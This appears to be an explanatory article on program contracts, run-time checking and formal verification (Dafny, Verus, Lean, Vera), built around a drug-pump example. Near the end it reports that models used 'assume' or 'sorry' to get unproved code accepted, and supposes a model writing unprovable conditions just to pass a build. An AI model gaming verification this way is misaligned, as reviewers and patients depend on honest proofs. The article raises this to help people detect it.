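A version of the game Snake, written for a first-year programming course, is at the other extreme. *Higher-order symbolic execution for contract verification and refutation* (2015) reports that 100 replays of a recorded game, without graphics, took 59 milliseconds with no contracts and almost 476 seconds with them, about 8,000 times as long. Most of the slowdown came from simple conditions that the program tested repeatedly. One of them checked only that a position consisted of two numbers, and switching it off made the game four times faster. Another game in the study used dependent contracts on functions extensively and avoided much of this repeated checking.

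Repeated checks can also make a program scale badly. *Exploiting Multiple Abstract Call Patterns for Optimizing Run-Time Checks* (Ferreiro, Jurjo-Rivas and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that goes through a list one item at a time. If the contract requires a valid list at every step, the checker goes through all the remaining items each time. For a list of 1,000 items, that means about 500,000 item checks instead of 1,000.

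Wrappers can multiply the work further. A checker has to wrap lists as well as functions, because another part of the program may change a list after the check. In *Collapsible Contracts*, Feltey, Greenman and colleagues (2018) sorted 1,000 points under a contract requiring each point's two coordinates to be whole numbers. The sort made 11,793 comparisons and read four coordinates in each, so about 47,000 checks should have been enough, but the program made 134,741,104. Every time the sort swapped two points, the checker added new wrappers to them, and each wrapper repeated the same test.

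Different wrappers may blame different code, so it would be wrong to keep one and discard the rest. Feltey and colleagues found a way to merge redundant wrappers while preserving the correct blame. They tested it on programs that mixed typed and untyped modules, where Racket uses contracts to protect the boundaries. In one benchmark, about half of the possible mixtures had run more than 580 times slower than the untyped version. After the change, all of them ran less than 4 times slower. Three other benchmarks still had slowdowns of more than 100 times, mainly because the method did not yet merge wrappers on classes and objects.

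Another remedy is to analyse the program before it runs and remove the checks that can never fail. Ferreiro and colleagues did this for Ciao, a version of the language Prolog. Their best method made one set of 18 programs 156 times faster, by geometric mean, than running them with every check switched on. On a second set, which included code for lists, heaps and search trees, the best average speedup was about 7 times.

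Programmers often switch checks off to reduce this overhead. Ferreiro and colleagues note that they tend to keep only occasional checks of very simple conditions. In Meyer's version of Eiffel, the default setting tested preconditions but not postconditions. Meyer reasoned that library functions have usually been tested thoroughly, while the new code that calls them may still contain bugs. For the pump, that setting would catch the zero concentration but miss the silent cap. When a model has just written the function, the function itself is new code, so its postcondition is worth checking.

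### What run-time checks cannot establish

Run-time checks cover only the calls that happen, so if every patient on a ward needs 10 mL/h or less, the pump contract will never detect the cap there. If a patient needs more, the contract detects the error only when that patient is already waiting for the drug. The program then needs a safe response, such as sounding an alarm and refusing to start the pump.

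Run-time checks can't establish some properties, however many checks the programmer adds. A check can loop through a finite list, but it can't establish that a higher dose leads to a higher rate for all possible doses. It can only test a sample of them. Dimoulas and colleagues give the example of a function that computes derivatives, the slopes of other functions. Its contract picks random points and compares the computed slope with an estimate at each one.

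Termination is another such property. A postcondition runs only after the function returns, so a function stuck in an endless loop never reaches it. A time limit can stop the function, but it can't show whether the function would have finished a second later.

Concurrency can undermine even a simple precondition, much as it did in Eisele's stock program. In Meyer's example, a caller checks that a queue has room, but another process fills it before the caller adds an item.

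Contracts can also introduce bugs. A condition may call ordinary functions, and if one of them changes the program's data, the program will behave differently depending on whether checking is on. Meyer therefore insists that functions used in contracts must not change anything.

A dependent contract and a dependent type can both contain the pump equation, with the actual dose, weight and concentration in it, but a computer checks them differently. A contract tests the equation on the values in each call, so the programmer only has to write the condition. A dependent type requires a proof, before the program runs, that the equation holds for every permitted input, and a person or a tool has to supply that proof. Some tools can also prove ordinary contracts in advance. *Groovy 6 features for formal method advocates* (Paul King, 2026) describes one for the language Groovy that leaves whatever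 it can't prove as a run-time check.

If the pump equation were written as a dependent type, the function with the silent cap would not compile, because the equation is false for any patient who needs more than 10 mL/h and so cannot be proved. With a run-time contract, the program compiles and runs normally until it is used for such a patient, and the contract fails only then.

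## How is a contract proved before the program runs?

A verifier converts a function and its contract into logical formulas and tries to prove them. If the formulas are true, the function meets its contract for every input that satisfies the precondition.

### Working backwards from the postcondition

Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, adapted earlier work by Robert Floyd into a notation that links code to its contract. Programmers now write it as {P} S {R} and call it a *Hoare triple*. It means that if P is true before the code S runs, and S finishes, then R is true afterwards. For example, {x > 9} x := x + 1 {x > 10} is a true triple. (The sign := stores the value on its right in the variable on its left.)

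Hoare's rule for assignment works backwards from the condition you want afterwards. Replacing the variable in that condition with the expression assigned to it gives the condition that must be true before the assignment. For example, x > 10 is true after x := x + 1 exactly when x + 1 > 10 was true before, which means x > 9.

In the 1970s Edsger Dijkstra turned such rules into a method of calculation. The *weakest precondition* of S for R, or wp(S, R), is the least demanding condition on the starting state that guarantees R at the end. Three rules cover code without loops:

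- *Assignment:* wp(x := f, R) is R with every x replaced by f.
- *Sequence:* wp(S; T, R) is wp(S, wp(T, R)). Handle the last statement first, then use the result as the target for the statement before it.
- *Branch:* wp(if B then S else T, R) is "if B, then wp(S, R); and if not B, then wp(T, R)".

To check a contract, a verifier calculates the weakest precondition of the function's body for the contract's postcondition. It then has to prove that the contract's precondition implies this weakest precondition.

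The capped pump function shows how this works. Let *D* be the amount of drug ordered per hour (dose × weight × 60 / 1000) and *c* the concentration:

```
rate := D / c
if rate > 10 { rate := 10 }
```

The postcondition is rate × *c* = *D*, without a tolerance because this calculation uses exact arithmetic. The branch rule gives:

- If rate > 10, then 10 × *c* = *D*.
- If rate ≤ 10, then rate × *c* = *D*.

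The assignment rule then replaces `rate` with *D*/*c*:

- If *D*/*c* > 10, then 10 × *c* = *D*.
- If *D*/*c* ≤ 10, then (*D*/*c*) × *c* = *D*.

When *c* is positive, the second line is always true. The first is false whenever *D*/*c* > 10, because 10 × *c* = *D* would make *D*/*c* exactly 10. The function is therefore correct only when *D*/*c* ≤ 10. The precondition *c* > 0 doesn't guarantee this. The 70 kg patient's order is a counterexample, because 21 / 1.6 = 13.125. The programmer can either remove the cap or add *D*/*c* ≤ 10 as a precondition, which would then have to be proved for every call.

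Loops need something more, because the calculation can't step back through an unknown number of passes. Hoare's rule uses an invariant *I*. If the loop's condition is *B* and its body is S, the rule says:

- If {*I* and *B*} S {*I*} is true, then {*I*} while *B* do S {*I* and not *B*} is true.

Hoare's example divides *x* by *y* through repeated subtraction. The program starts with a remainder *r* = *x* and a quotient *q* = 0. While *r* is at least *y*, it subtracts *y* from *r* and adds 1 to *q*. The invariant is *x* = *r* + *y* × *q*. Each pass moves one *y* from the remainder to the product, so the sum doesn't change. When the loop stops, the invariant still holds and *r* is less than *y*, so *q* and *r* are the correct quotient and remainder.

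The proof holds for every *x* and *y*, even *y* = 0, which makes the loop run forever. It is still valid in that case because a Hoare triple covers only programs that finish. To rule out endless loops, a verifier must prove termination separately.

### The maximum of an array

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, which uses an SMT solver called Z3. This Dafny method finds the largest number in an array:

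```
method Maximum(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires 0 < a.Length   // the array isn't empty
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m   // nothing is larger than m
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m    // m is in the array
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && a[k] == m
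  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, and the `ensures` lines are the postcondition. The postcondition is that no element of the array exceeds the result and that the result is itself an element. Positions in the array start at 0, and `==>` means "implies".

Both promises are necessary. A method that always returned `a[0]` would satisfy the promise that the result is an element, even when another element is larger. A similar function in *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) promises only that no element exceeds the result. It starts its running value at 0, so for an array containing −3 and −5 it returns 0, which is an upper bound but not the maximum. Debian's *maximum.dfy*, a copy of one of Dafny's example files, includes a proof, which Dafny finds without help, that the two promises together allow only one answer.

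The invariant makes the same two promises about the part of the array that the loop has already read. Let *n* be the array's length, and let *J*(*i*, *m*) stand for the whole invariant:

- *Range:* 1 ≤ *i* ≤ *n*
- *Bound:* for all *k*, if 0 ≤ *k* < *i*, then a[*k*] ≤ *m*
- *Member:* for some *k*, 0 ≤ *k* < *i* and a[*k*] = *m*

The verifier has to prove three main formulas:

```
Entry:  if n > 0
        then J(1, a[0])

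Pass:   if J(i, m) and i < n
        then (if a[i] > m then J(i+1, a[i]))
         and (if a[i] ≤ m then J(i+1, m))

Exit:   if J(i, m) and i ≥ n
        then (for all k, if 0 ≤ k < n then a[k] ≤ m)
         and (for some k, 0 ≤ k < n and a[k] = m)
```

*Entry* requires the invariant to be true when the loop starts. At that point the program has read only a[0], and *m* equals a[0], so Bound and Member are both true with *k* = 0.

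*Pass* is the condition that one pass keeps the invariant true, and it is derived using the weakest-precondition rules. The loop body ends with `i := i + 1`, which turns the target *J*(*i*, *m*) into *J*(*i*+1, *m*). The branch rule then splits this in two, and the assignment `m := a[i]` replaces *m* with a[*i*] in one half. Wang (2019), in *Proving Correctness of Loops*, does the same calculation for an Eiffel version that guarantees only the upper bound.

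If a[*i*] > *m*, then a[*i*] is greater than every earlier element, because each of those is at most *m*, and a[*i*] is itself an element. If a[*i*] ≤ *m*, the old *m* is still at least as large as every element read so far, and it is still an element. In both cases *i* + 1 is at most *n*, because *i* was less than *n*.

*Exit* requires the invariant to imply the postcondition when the loop stops. The loop stops when *i* ≥ *n*, and Range guarantees *i* ≤ *n*, so *i* = *n*. Bound and Member then cover the whole array.

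To prove a formula, the verifier uses the solver to search for values that make it false. Shah and colleagues show this for their upper-bound function, which they wrote for Verus, a verifier for the language Rust. In the query, the invariant is true before a pass and false afterwards. Some position *j* must then hold an element larger than the new bound. If *j* comes before *i*, the old invariant rules this out. If *j* equals *i*, the new bound is at least a[*i*]. No other position is possible, so the solver reports that no such values exist, which proves the formula. The simplified query fits on half a page, but the real one has about 6,000 lines because Verus adds many general facts about arrays and other standard types.

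Now suppose someone reverses the comparison and writes `if a[i] < m`. *Entry* and *Exit* don't change, because the comparison isn't in them. *Pass* becomes:

```
Pass:   if J(i, m) and i < n
        then (if a[i] < m then J(i+1, a[i]))
         and (if a[i] ≥ m then J(i+1, m))
```

This is false for the array [3, 5], where the loop starts with *m* = 3 and *i* = 1. Since 5 is not less than 3, *m* stays at 3, and after the pass Bound would require 5 ≤ 3. Dafny reports that the loop doesn't maintain the Bound invariant. It reports no error for Member, because the reversed program finds the minimum, which is also an element of the array.

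Some verifiers also report an input that causes the failure. In King's Groovy example, a function returns the larger of two numbers. When the programmer swaps its branches, the error message shows that it fails on `max(-1, 0)`, a call that no test had included.

Verifiers also prove formulas that nobody wrote down. Each time the method reads `a[i]`, Dafny must prove that *i* is a valid position. It must also prove that the program never divides by zero, so Dafny would reject the pump function unless a precondition or an earlier test ruled out a zero concentration.

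### What the author has to supply

The loop in `Maximum` has two statements and needs three invariants. Solvers usually can't find invariants like these, so a person or a model has to write them. An invariant must be strong enough to help prove the postcondition but weak enough to stay true after every pass. If the author leaves out `i <= a.Length`, Dafny rejects the method even though the code is correct. Dafny's only information about earlier passes comes from the invariants, and without that one they allow `i` to be past the end of the array.

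To prove termination, the author may have to supply a *termination measure*, a quantity that shrinks on every pass and can't shrink forever. Here it is `a.Length - i`, which Dafny guesses from the loop's condition. Without this check, a loop with an empty body could pass verification even though it never ends, because, as Dafny's guide for beginners points out, a loop that does nothing easily preserves its invariants.

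Contracts also have to be strong enough for the code that relies on them. Dafny checks each method separately, using only the contracts of the methods it calls. The guide's example is an absolute-value method whose contract guarantees only that the result is zero or more. Dafny can't prove from this that the absolute value of 3 is 3, because a method that always returned 0 would meet the same contract. Checking methods separately keeps verification fast and lets a programmer rewrite a method without breaking its callers' proofs, as long as the contract stays the same.

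Sometimes the author has to add an assertion, a claim in the middle of the code that the solver proves and can then use. One programmer ran a maximum method on an array containing 40 and 10, and Dafny couldn't prove that the result was 40. Wilcox explains in *assertion violation when verifying max function in dafny* that a "for all" fact covers infinitely many values, so the solver needs a way to choose which ones to try. It applies the fact only to expressions that match a pattern such as `a[k]`, called a *trigger*. The claim "the result is 40" contains no expression of that form, so the solver never used the promise that no element exceeds the result. Adding `assert v >= a[0];`, where `v` is the result, fixed the problem.

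Other missing steps can look just as trivial. *Dissect-and-Restore* (2025) gives the example of proving that a proper subset is smaller than the set that contains it. A Dafny user has to assert that removing the larger set's elements from the smaller set leaves nothing.

Harder proofs need *ghost code*, which exists only for the proof and which the compiler removes. It can include variables that record a program's history, such as which points of a network a search has visited, and lemmas, which are facts that the author proves once and uses in several places. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (Bai, Hawblitzel and Lattuada, 2025) explains that in Verus, specification functions have the label `spec`, proof functions have the label `proof`, and executable functions have neither. The specification and proof together can be longer than the executable code. For example, a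 linked list in *Verus* (2023) has 151 lines of executable code, 116 of specification and 118 of proof.

### Why proofs time out or break after a small edit

When Dafny rejects a program, either the program doesn't meet its contract or the solver hasn't found the proof. These cases can be hard to tell apart, especially when the solver runs out of time.

"For all" facts are the most common cause of trouble. If a trigger is too narrow, the solver never uses a fact it needs. If the trigger is too broad, each use creates new expressions that match more triggers, and the search can grow exponentially. Bai and colleagues describe how different tools balance these risks. Dafny makes many facts available by default, so beginners need fewer hints. Verus makes fewer available to answer quickly. It leaves out 49 facts about lists, sets and similar collections that Dafny always includes, but users can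 import them when a proof needs them.

Multiplying or dividing one variable by another also causes difficulty, because no algorithm can settle every question about such arithmetic on whole numbers. Dafny's guide to optimising verification says that the solver uses incomplete methods for this arithmetic and often stops without an answer. The pump contract contains two products of variables and the function divides by a variable, so its author might have to split the proof into small algebraic steps. This difficulty has little to do with how hard the function is for a person to understand.

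An edit that doesn't change a program's behavior can also make a successful proof fail. The solver makes many choices during its search that are arbitrary at first, and some depend on variable names or the order of definitions. Renaming a variable may therefore change the search order, causing the solver to run out of time before it reaches the proof it found earlier.

Dafny's *What is brittleness?* (2023) gives the example of a short function that adds two fractions. Its proof succeeds in Dafny 3.13.1 but fails in version 4. Even in the older version, adding a line that stores the sum in an unused variable makes the proof fail. Removing one of the two postconditions also makes it fail, although this leaves Dafny with less to prove.

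In *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026) measured the problem by shuffling the order of statements in solver queries, which can't change the right answer. They ran about 60,000 versions through Z3 and another widely used solver, cvc5. They called a query unstable if the standard deviation of its running times was at least as large as their average, or if some versions finished and others timed out, and they used statistical tests to rule out chance. In most groups, fewer than 15 percent of queries were unstable. The highest figure was 29 percent, for Z3 on difficult queries from model checkers. Slower queries also varied more, even relative to their average time.

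The study gives no separate figures for Dafny or Verus, so we can't tell from its percentages how often proofs in those tools will break. But the link with difficulty suggests that instability will get worse as proofs grow. Instability can also mislead the programmer about where the problem is. According to hmijail, in *Some further details on how Darum works*, verification may fail after an edit to one part of a Dafny file because the work needed to check a different part has changed.

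Instability makes a verifier reject correct programs, so a person or model may waste time "repairing" code that was already correct. It doesn't make the verifier accept wrong programs, because a valid proof is still valid if it was found by luck. Dafny has a command that repeats a proof with different random choices, which can reveal a fragile proof before an edit breaks it. Dafny's guide recommends acting if the amount of work the solver does varies by more than 20 percent between runs.

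### Three ways to write the same contract

Consider a function that returns the element at position *i* of an array. Its precondition is that *i* must be a valid position. In Dafny, the programmer writes this as a contract:

```
function Get(a: seq<int>, i: int): int
  requires 0 <= i < |a|
{
  a[i]
}
```

Here `seq<int>` is an array that the program can't change, and `|a|` is its length. Wherever the program calls `Get`, Dafny uses the solver to try to prove that the index is in range. Verus works much the same way, but it adds contracts to Rust, an existing language. Rust's rules limit which parts of a program can change the same data, so the verifier has less to prove about memory.

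Liquid Haskell, which adds refinement types to the language Haskell, puts the condition in the type of the argument:

```
{-@ get :: a:Vector Int -> {i:Int | 0 <= i && i < vlen a} -> Int @-}
get :: Vector Int -> Int -> Int
get a i = a ! i
```

The first line requires *i* to be an integer that is at least 0 and less than the length of `a`. If a program passes an integer *j* as *i*, the type checker has to prove that the facts known at that point imply 0 ≤ *j* < length. For example, it will accept a call inside an `if` that has tested both conditions. *Refinement Types* (2020), a tutorial by Ranjit Jhala and Niki Vazou, shows how to build such a checker, including this use of `if` conditions. It also covers how a checker can infer refinements, which saves the programmer from writing many of the intermediate conditions.

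Liquid Haskell automates much of the proof by keeping conditions simple enough for the solver to decide reliably. Programmers can use more complex conditions, but they then have to write more of the proof. F*, a language built for verification, has both refinement types and full dependent types. It uses a solver for routine steps, and its users write proofs for the rest.

In Lean, which has dependent types, the function takes a proof as an extra argument:

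```
def get (a : Array Int) (i : Nat) (h : i < a.size) : Int :=
  a[i]'h
```

The type `Nat` contains only whole numbers from zero up, so the only remaining condition is that *i* is less than the array's size. In Lean, this statement is itself a type, and a proof of it is a value of that type. A caller must supply such a value as `h`. It can come from an `if`:

```
if h : i < a.size then get a i h else 0
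```

In the `then` branch, `h` is a proof that the test succeeded. If the caller leaves out the test and has no other proof, the program doesn't compile.

Larger statements need longer proofs, which people usually write as a series of *tactics*, or commands that build the proof. This Lean theorem covers a small part of the array-maximum proof, that updating *m* never makes it smaller:

```
theorem update (x m : Int) : m ≤ (if x > m then x else m) := by
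  split
  · omega
  · omega
```

The tactic `split` creates one case for each branch. `omega`, an automatic procedure for whole-number arithmetic, then finds a proof for each case. A bug in `omega` shouldn't cause Lean to accept a false theorem, because Lean's kernel checks every proof `omega` produces.

Rocq, formerly called Coq, is based on a logic similar to Lean's and also has a kernel. Lean has its own compiler, while Rocq users typically run their verified programs by translating them into another language, such as OCaml.

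| | Contracts with a solver (Dafny, Verus) | Refinement types (Liquid Haskell, F*) | Dependent types with written proofs (Lean, Rocq) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is automatic | Most proof steps, once the author has supplied invariants and hints | Most checks of simple conditions; Liquid Haskell also infers many conditions | Checking the proof; tactics find some of the steps |
| What the author can express | Most properties of a program's inputs, results and data | In Liquid Haskell, mainly conditions the solver can decide; in F*, almost any property | Almost any mathematical statement, including ones about whole programming languages |
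| What people must trust, besides the specification | The translation into formulas, the built-in facts, the solver and the compiler | The type checker, the solver and the compiler | The kernel, any added axioms, and the compiler or translation |

More automation generally means less control over how a proof breaks. *Incremental Proof Development in Dafny with Module-Based Induction* (Ho and Pit-Claudel, 2024) says that Dafny proofs tend to become gradually less stable until checking takes far too long, which leaves the user little to investigate. A Coq proof usually breaks early and shows which statements still need proof, but the author has to write many more steps. Language models seem to benefit from the automation. In *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), most of the models tested did best in Dafny when given the same contracts in Dafny, Verus and Lean.

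All these tools let an author skip a proof. In Dafny, `assume` makes the verifier accept a claim as true, and in Lean, `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. Zhao and colleagues found that models sometimes used these commands to get programs accepted, so anyone checking a model's proof should search for them first.

The greatest difference in what must be trusted is between the solver and the kernel. Shah and colleagues count 519,367 lines of code in Z3 and 358,294 in cvc5, and note that researchers have found bugs in existing solvers. Solvers can write out proofs for a separate program to check, but this slows them down, and verifiers such as Dafny and Verus don't check those proofs.

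Sundance, a solver built by Shah and colleagues, has only 13,612 lines of code and produces a proof for each formula it reports as valid. In their tests, a separate checker confirmed all but one of these proofs, and timed out on that one. Sundance supported the types of reasoning needed for 91 percent of a set of Verus queries that its developers had not used while building it, and it solved 90 percent of the supported queries within a minute. Z3 solved 99.8 percent without producing proofs, but the comparison favours Z3 because the queries came from projects whose developers had already revised their code until Z3 could verify it. If solvers like Sundance catch up with Z3, Verus and Dafny users could keep most of the automation without having to trust the solver, although they would still have to trust the translation from program to formulas.

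## Do lighter checks help, and can they grow into proofs?

Writing a contract takes much less work than proving that the code meets it. A programmer can write the contract first, check it at run time, and do the proof later or only for the most important functions. Such light checks have caught real bugs in human-written and AI-written code. They work much better when someone has stated the rule that the code must follow.

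### One contract, checked four ways

Consider the pump function with the silent cap. Its postcondition requires rate × concentration to equal the amount of drug ordered per hour. Without rewriting that line, a team can check it in four ways:

- *At run time.* The program tests the equation on every call, and detects the cap when a patient first needs more than 10 mL/h.
- *By random testing.* Before release, a tool generates orders that satisfy the precondition, runs the function on each and tests the equation. If one generated order in ten needs more than 10 mL/h, the chance that 100 orders all miss the cap is about 1 in 38,000.
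- *With a solver.* A verifier searches for any order that breaks the equation, however rare.
- *With a written proof.* If the solver gives up, a person or a model can write out the argument for a proof assistant to check.

*Property-based testing* checks a program against a stated rule using random inputs. It is bad at finding rare bugs, since a bug that affects one input in a million takes about a million tests to find. Theorem Labs, a verification company, is working on a method between random testing and proof. It combines random tests with partial evaluation, which simplifies a program in advance using what is already known about its inputs. The number of tests then grows with the logarithm of the bug's rarity, so a bug a thousand times rarer needs a fixed number of extra tests instead of a thousand times as many. The company demonstrated the method on a known bug in Anthropic's code,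 so the demonstration doesn't show how well it finds unknown bugs.

SPARK, a subset of the Ada programming language for safety-critical software, has used graded checking in industry for years. AdaCore, which maintains SPARK's tools, and the defence company Thales defined five levels of assurance:

| Level | What the tools have established | Pump errors ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Stone | The code keeps to SPARK's restrictions | None |
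| Bronze | The program never reads a variable before it has a value | None |
| Silver | No run-time errors, such as division by zero | Zero concentration |
| Gold | Key properties that the team has chosen | Any that those properties cover |
| Platinum | The full specification | All except the wrong weight |

Their guidance recommends Silver as the default for critical software and Platinum only for the few parts that justify the effort. SPARK contracts are ordinary Ada expressions, so a team can compile them as run-time checks, prove them, or do both. But a contract that has to run can't include a condition about every possible whole number, because a program can't check them all.

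### When the solver can't decide

When a solver can neither prove nor refute a contract, Dafny rejects the program until the author adds hints that let the proof succeed.

Cormac Flanagan proposed a more lenient rule in *Hybrid Type Checking* (2006). His system uses refinement types. When a value moves from one type to another, the checker uses a prover to test whether the first type's condition implies the second's. If the prover proves the implication, no further check is needed there. If it disproves the implication, the compiler rejects the program. If it does neither, the compiler accepts the program but inserts a run-time check. Correct programs therefore always compile, but some wrong ones do too, and their errors appear only when an inserted check fails.

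Flanagan's method assumes that the programmer has written the whole condition, even if the prover cannot always check it. In *Gradual Program Verification* (2018), Johannes Bader, Jonathan Aldrich and Éric Tanter let the programmer write "?" for the missing part of a contract. Suppose a function calls `pump_rate`, which requires a positive concentration, and the function's own precondition is just "?". The missing part might require a positive concentration, so the verifier accepts the call and adds a run-time check. If the precondition is "? and concentration = 0", no replacement for "?" could make the call valid, so the verifier rejects it.

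Bader and colleagues also proved that making a contract less precise never causes a new error, either in the verifier or at run time. A team can therefore add detail to its contracts gradually. If a new condition makes the program fail, the condition conflicts with the code or the other contracts, and the failure is not caused by contracts that are still incomplete.

SPARK's prover lists every check it couldn't prove, and the engineers decide how to handle each one. They can add hints, try another solver, justify the check in a written review, or test the function with its contracts switched on. A proof about one function assumes that the functions it calls meet their contracts, so if the team has tested one of those functions but not proved it, the proof depends on the tests.

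If a contract is checked at run time when the solver can't prove it, people and models don't have to rewrite correct code to satisfy the solver. But a program can then compile with none of its difficult contracts proved. A model told to make the build pass could exploit this by writing a condition too complicated for the solver. Reviewers therefore need a list of which contracts the tool proved and which it left for run time.

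### Vera, MoonBit and Groovy

Three recent projects offer contracts for checking code that models write. Vera is a new language with compulsory contracts, MoonBit is a young general-purpose language that has added proofs, and Groovy lets programmers add contracts to existing code.

Allan (2026), in *Vera*, describes a language designed for models to write. Every function must have a precondition, a postcondition and a list of effects, such as using the network. There are no variable names. This function subtracts a number of requested items from a stock:

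```
public fn reserve(@Int, @Int -> @Int)
  requires(@Int.0 <= @Int.1)
  ensures(@Int.result == @Int.1 - @Int.0)
  effects(pure)
{
  @Int.1 - @Int.0
}
```

`@Int.0` means the most recent integer, which here is the request, and `@Int.1` means the one before it, the stock. Allan's reason for dropping names is that models choose misleading ones, reuse them wrongly and lose track of what they refer to. But a model can also get an index wrong. If it swaps the two indices only in the body, the contract catches the mistake. If it also swaps them in the postcondition, the check passes and the function returns a negative number whenever the request is smaller than the stock. A human reader may also miss the mistake, because the code has no names to show which number is the stock.

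Vera's compiler uses Z3 to prove the contracts it can and turns the others into run-time checks. A separate command generates tests from the contracts. Error messages explain how to fix the problem and include sample code, because the expected reader is a model. Vera requires every function to have a contract, but this doesn't guarantee that the contract is useful. One of Allan's examples has the postcondition `ensures(true)`, which any result satisfies.

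MoonBit 0.9 added syntax for contracts and loop invariants to the language. The command `moon prove` translates them into formulas for solvers such as Z3. In MoonBit's main example, a binary search, the caller must supply a sorted array. The function must return either a position that holds the target or, if the target isn't in the array, nothing. The loop invariants are that everything to the left of the remaining search range is smaller than the target and everything to the right is larger.

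AI agents helped write much of that proof and of another about AVL trees, which are search trees that rebalance themselves. The developer supplies the code and the contract, the model proposes invariants and intermediate claims, and the solver checks them. These examples show that the process can work on standard algorithms. MoonBit hopes proofs will become as routine as tests, but it gives no success rate to support this.

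Groovy runs on the same platform as Java, and version 6 includes run-time contracts. As King explains, the tool that proves them, `groovy-verify`, is a separate experimental project. It reads the same annotations, so a team can start with run-time checks and later try to prove the contracts of a few important functions. It reports "skipped" for anything outside the part of the language it can model.

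One of King's examples shows why a team should keep the run-time check after a proof succeeds. Binary search needs the midpoint of two positions, and the obvious formula is (low + high) / 2. If the sum is too large for a 32-bit integer, it wraps round to a negative number. This bug stayed in Java's standard library for nine years. By default, `groovy-verify` treats integers as unlimited in size, which makes the formula correct, so it finds the bug only if the programmer switches on overflow checking. A run-time contract would fail on the first call that overflowed, whatever the verifier's settings. King's project guards against such mismatches between the verifier's model and the running program by running proved contracts on a grid of inputs with the verifier off.

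The tool can also suggest a missing precondition when a proof fails. This saves typing, but the suggestion needs review. For the capped pump function, a precondition limiting the required rate to 10 mL/h would make the proof succeed but leave the function unusable for the 70 kg patient.

King reports that `groovy-verify` has proved 23 problems from a set for Verus, as well as several well-known sorting and searching algorithms. King also suggests that developers will ask an agent to "make this correct and prove it", but no figures support this yet.

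### A new language or a familiar one?

*Which programming language is best suited for LLM-based generation?* (2026) recommends a new language made for models, with as many built-in checks as possible. The essay argues that strict types and similar checks can be worth having even if people find them inconvenient, because a model will write the code.

The usual objection is that models write best in the languages they have seen most often. Popular languages also have more libraries and more people who can review the code. The essay itself predicts that Python or JavaScript will probably win in practice. MoonBit criticises Dafny, Lean and Rocq for their lack of libraries and industrial users, but a new language has the same problem at first.

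*VeraBench* offers a small test of the objection. Six models solved 50 problems in Vera, Python and TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. Vera was newer than the models' training data, so they had to learn it from a reference document. The table shows how often their programs ran and gave the right answer:

| Model | Python | TypeScript | Vera | Vera minus Python (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
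| Kimi K2.5 | 86% | 91% | 100% | +14 |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 88% | 79% | 83% | −5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 96% | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 96% | 88% | −8 |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 83% | 78% | −15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 88% | 79% | −17 |

Five of the six models did worse in Vera than in Python. The average score was 86.5 percent in Vera and 92.5 percent in Python. Allan emphasises the exception, Kimi K2.5, and says three models did better in Vera than in TypeScript, although the table shows only two. Each score comes from a single run, and Allan warns that the results vary a lot.

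The unfamiliar language seems to have hurt the models' results, but six points is a modest loss for a language they had never seen. Current models are much stronger than these six, so the gap may be different now. The benchmark doesn't show whether Vera's contracts or its lack of names improved the code, because it didn't test a version of Vera without contracts or one with names. Its 50 separate problems also can't test Allan's main argument, that models have more trouble keeping a large program consistent than getting the syntax right.

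### Types that steer the model

*No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) distinguishes rules that every program should follow, such as using memory safely, from rules specific to one program, such as "each voter votes once". A type checker enforces rules of the first kind without a written specification, so it is the easiest check to apply to a model's code.

A type checker normally examines finished code, but it can also help while a language model is writing it. The model produces text in small pieces called tokens, choosing each from a list of likely candidates. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025), Niels Mündler and colleagues removed candidates that could not lead to a program with correct types.

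An unfinished expression is hard to check because it may have the wrong type now and the right type later. Suppose a function needs text and the model has written `num`, which is a number. The checker shouldn't reject it yet, because the model might go on to write `num.toString()`, which converts the number to text. Mündler and colleagues' method searches for a sequence of operations that leads from the current type to the required one, and blocks the token if there is none.

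The tests used TypeScript versions of two standard sets of short programming tasks, and six open models of 2 to 34 billion parameters. Blocking type errors cut the number of programs that failed to compile by more than half. Blocking only syntax errors would have cut it by less than a tenth, because about 94 percent of the compilation errors were type errors. In relative terms, the share of programs that gave correct answers rose by only a few percent when models wrote or translated code, but by more than a third when they repaired code that didn't compile.

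That difference is to be expected, since a program can have no type errors and still compute the wrong thing. The method also needs access to the model's token choices, which vendors of closed models usually don't provide. A coding agent can get some of the same benefit by compiling its program, reading the errors and trying again.

### Postconditions that models write

A model can try to infer the rules specific to one program from comments and documentation. Madeline Endres and colleagues tested this in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2024). They asked models, including GPT-4, to write postconditions for Java functions in Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from open-source projects. Each bug comes with the faulty code, the corrected code and a set of tests. A postcondition counted as catching a bug if it failed during the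 tests on the faulty version and held throughout the tests on the corrected version.

The models' postconditions caught 64 bugs, an early sign that a model could write a useful check without a person supplying the rule. But to count these bugs, the researchers needed the corrected code to tell whether a failed check meant a bug in the function or a mistake in the postcondition. They also used tests already known to trigger each bug. A programmer looking for an unknown bug has neither the corrected code nor such tests.

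In later systems, the model also looked for the triggering input. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built an agent that reads Python code, infers properties the code should have and writes property-based tests for them. The agent found hundreds of potential bugs in widely used packages such as NumPy and pandas. The researchers then reviewed the reports by hand, with more effort than they would spend reviewing their own code, to avoid sending false alarms to the volunteers who maintain those packages.

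*The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes a related system, Code-Augur, which writes the model's assumptions about a program into the code as checks. A *fuzzer*, a tool that runs a program on huge numbers of varied inputs, then searches for inputs that make the checks fail. In one image-processing library, a function appears to confirm that two colour formats match, but it skips the comparison for a special "any format" value, so a malicious file can get past it. A model reading the code could easily miss this and accept the function as safe. If the assumption that the formats match is written as a check, the fuzzer can look for a file that violates it.

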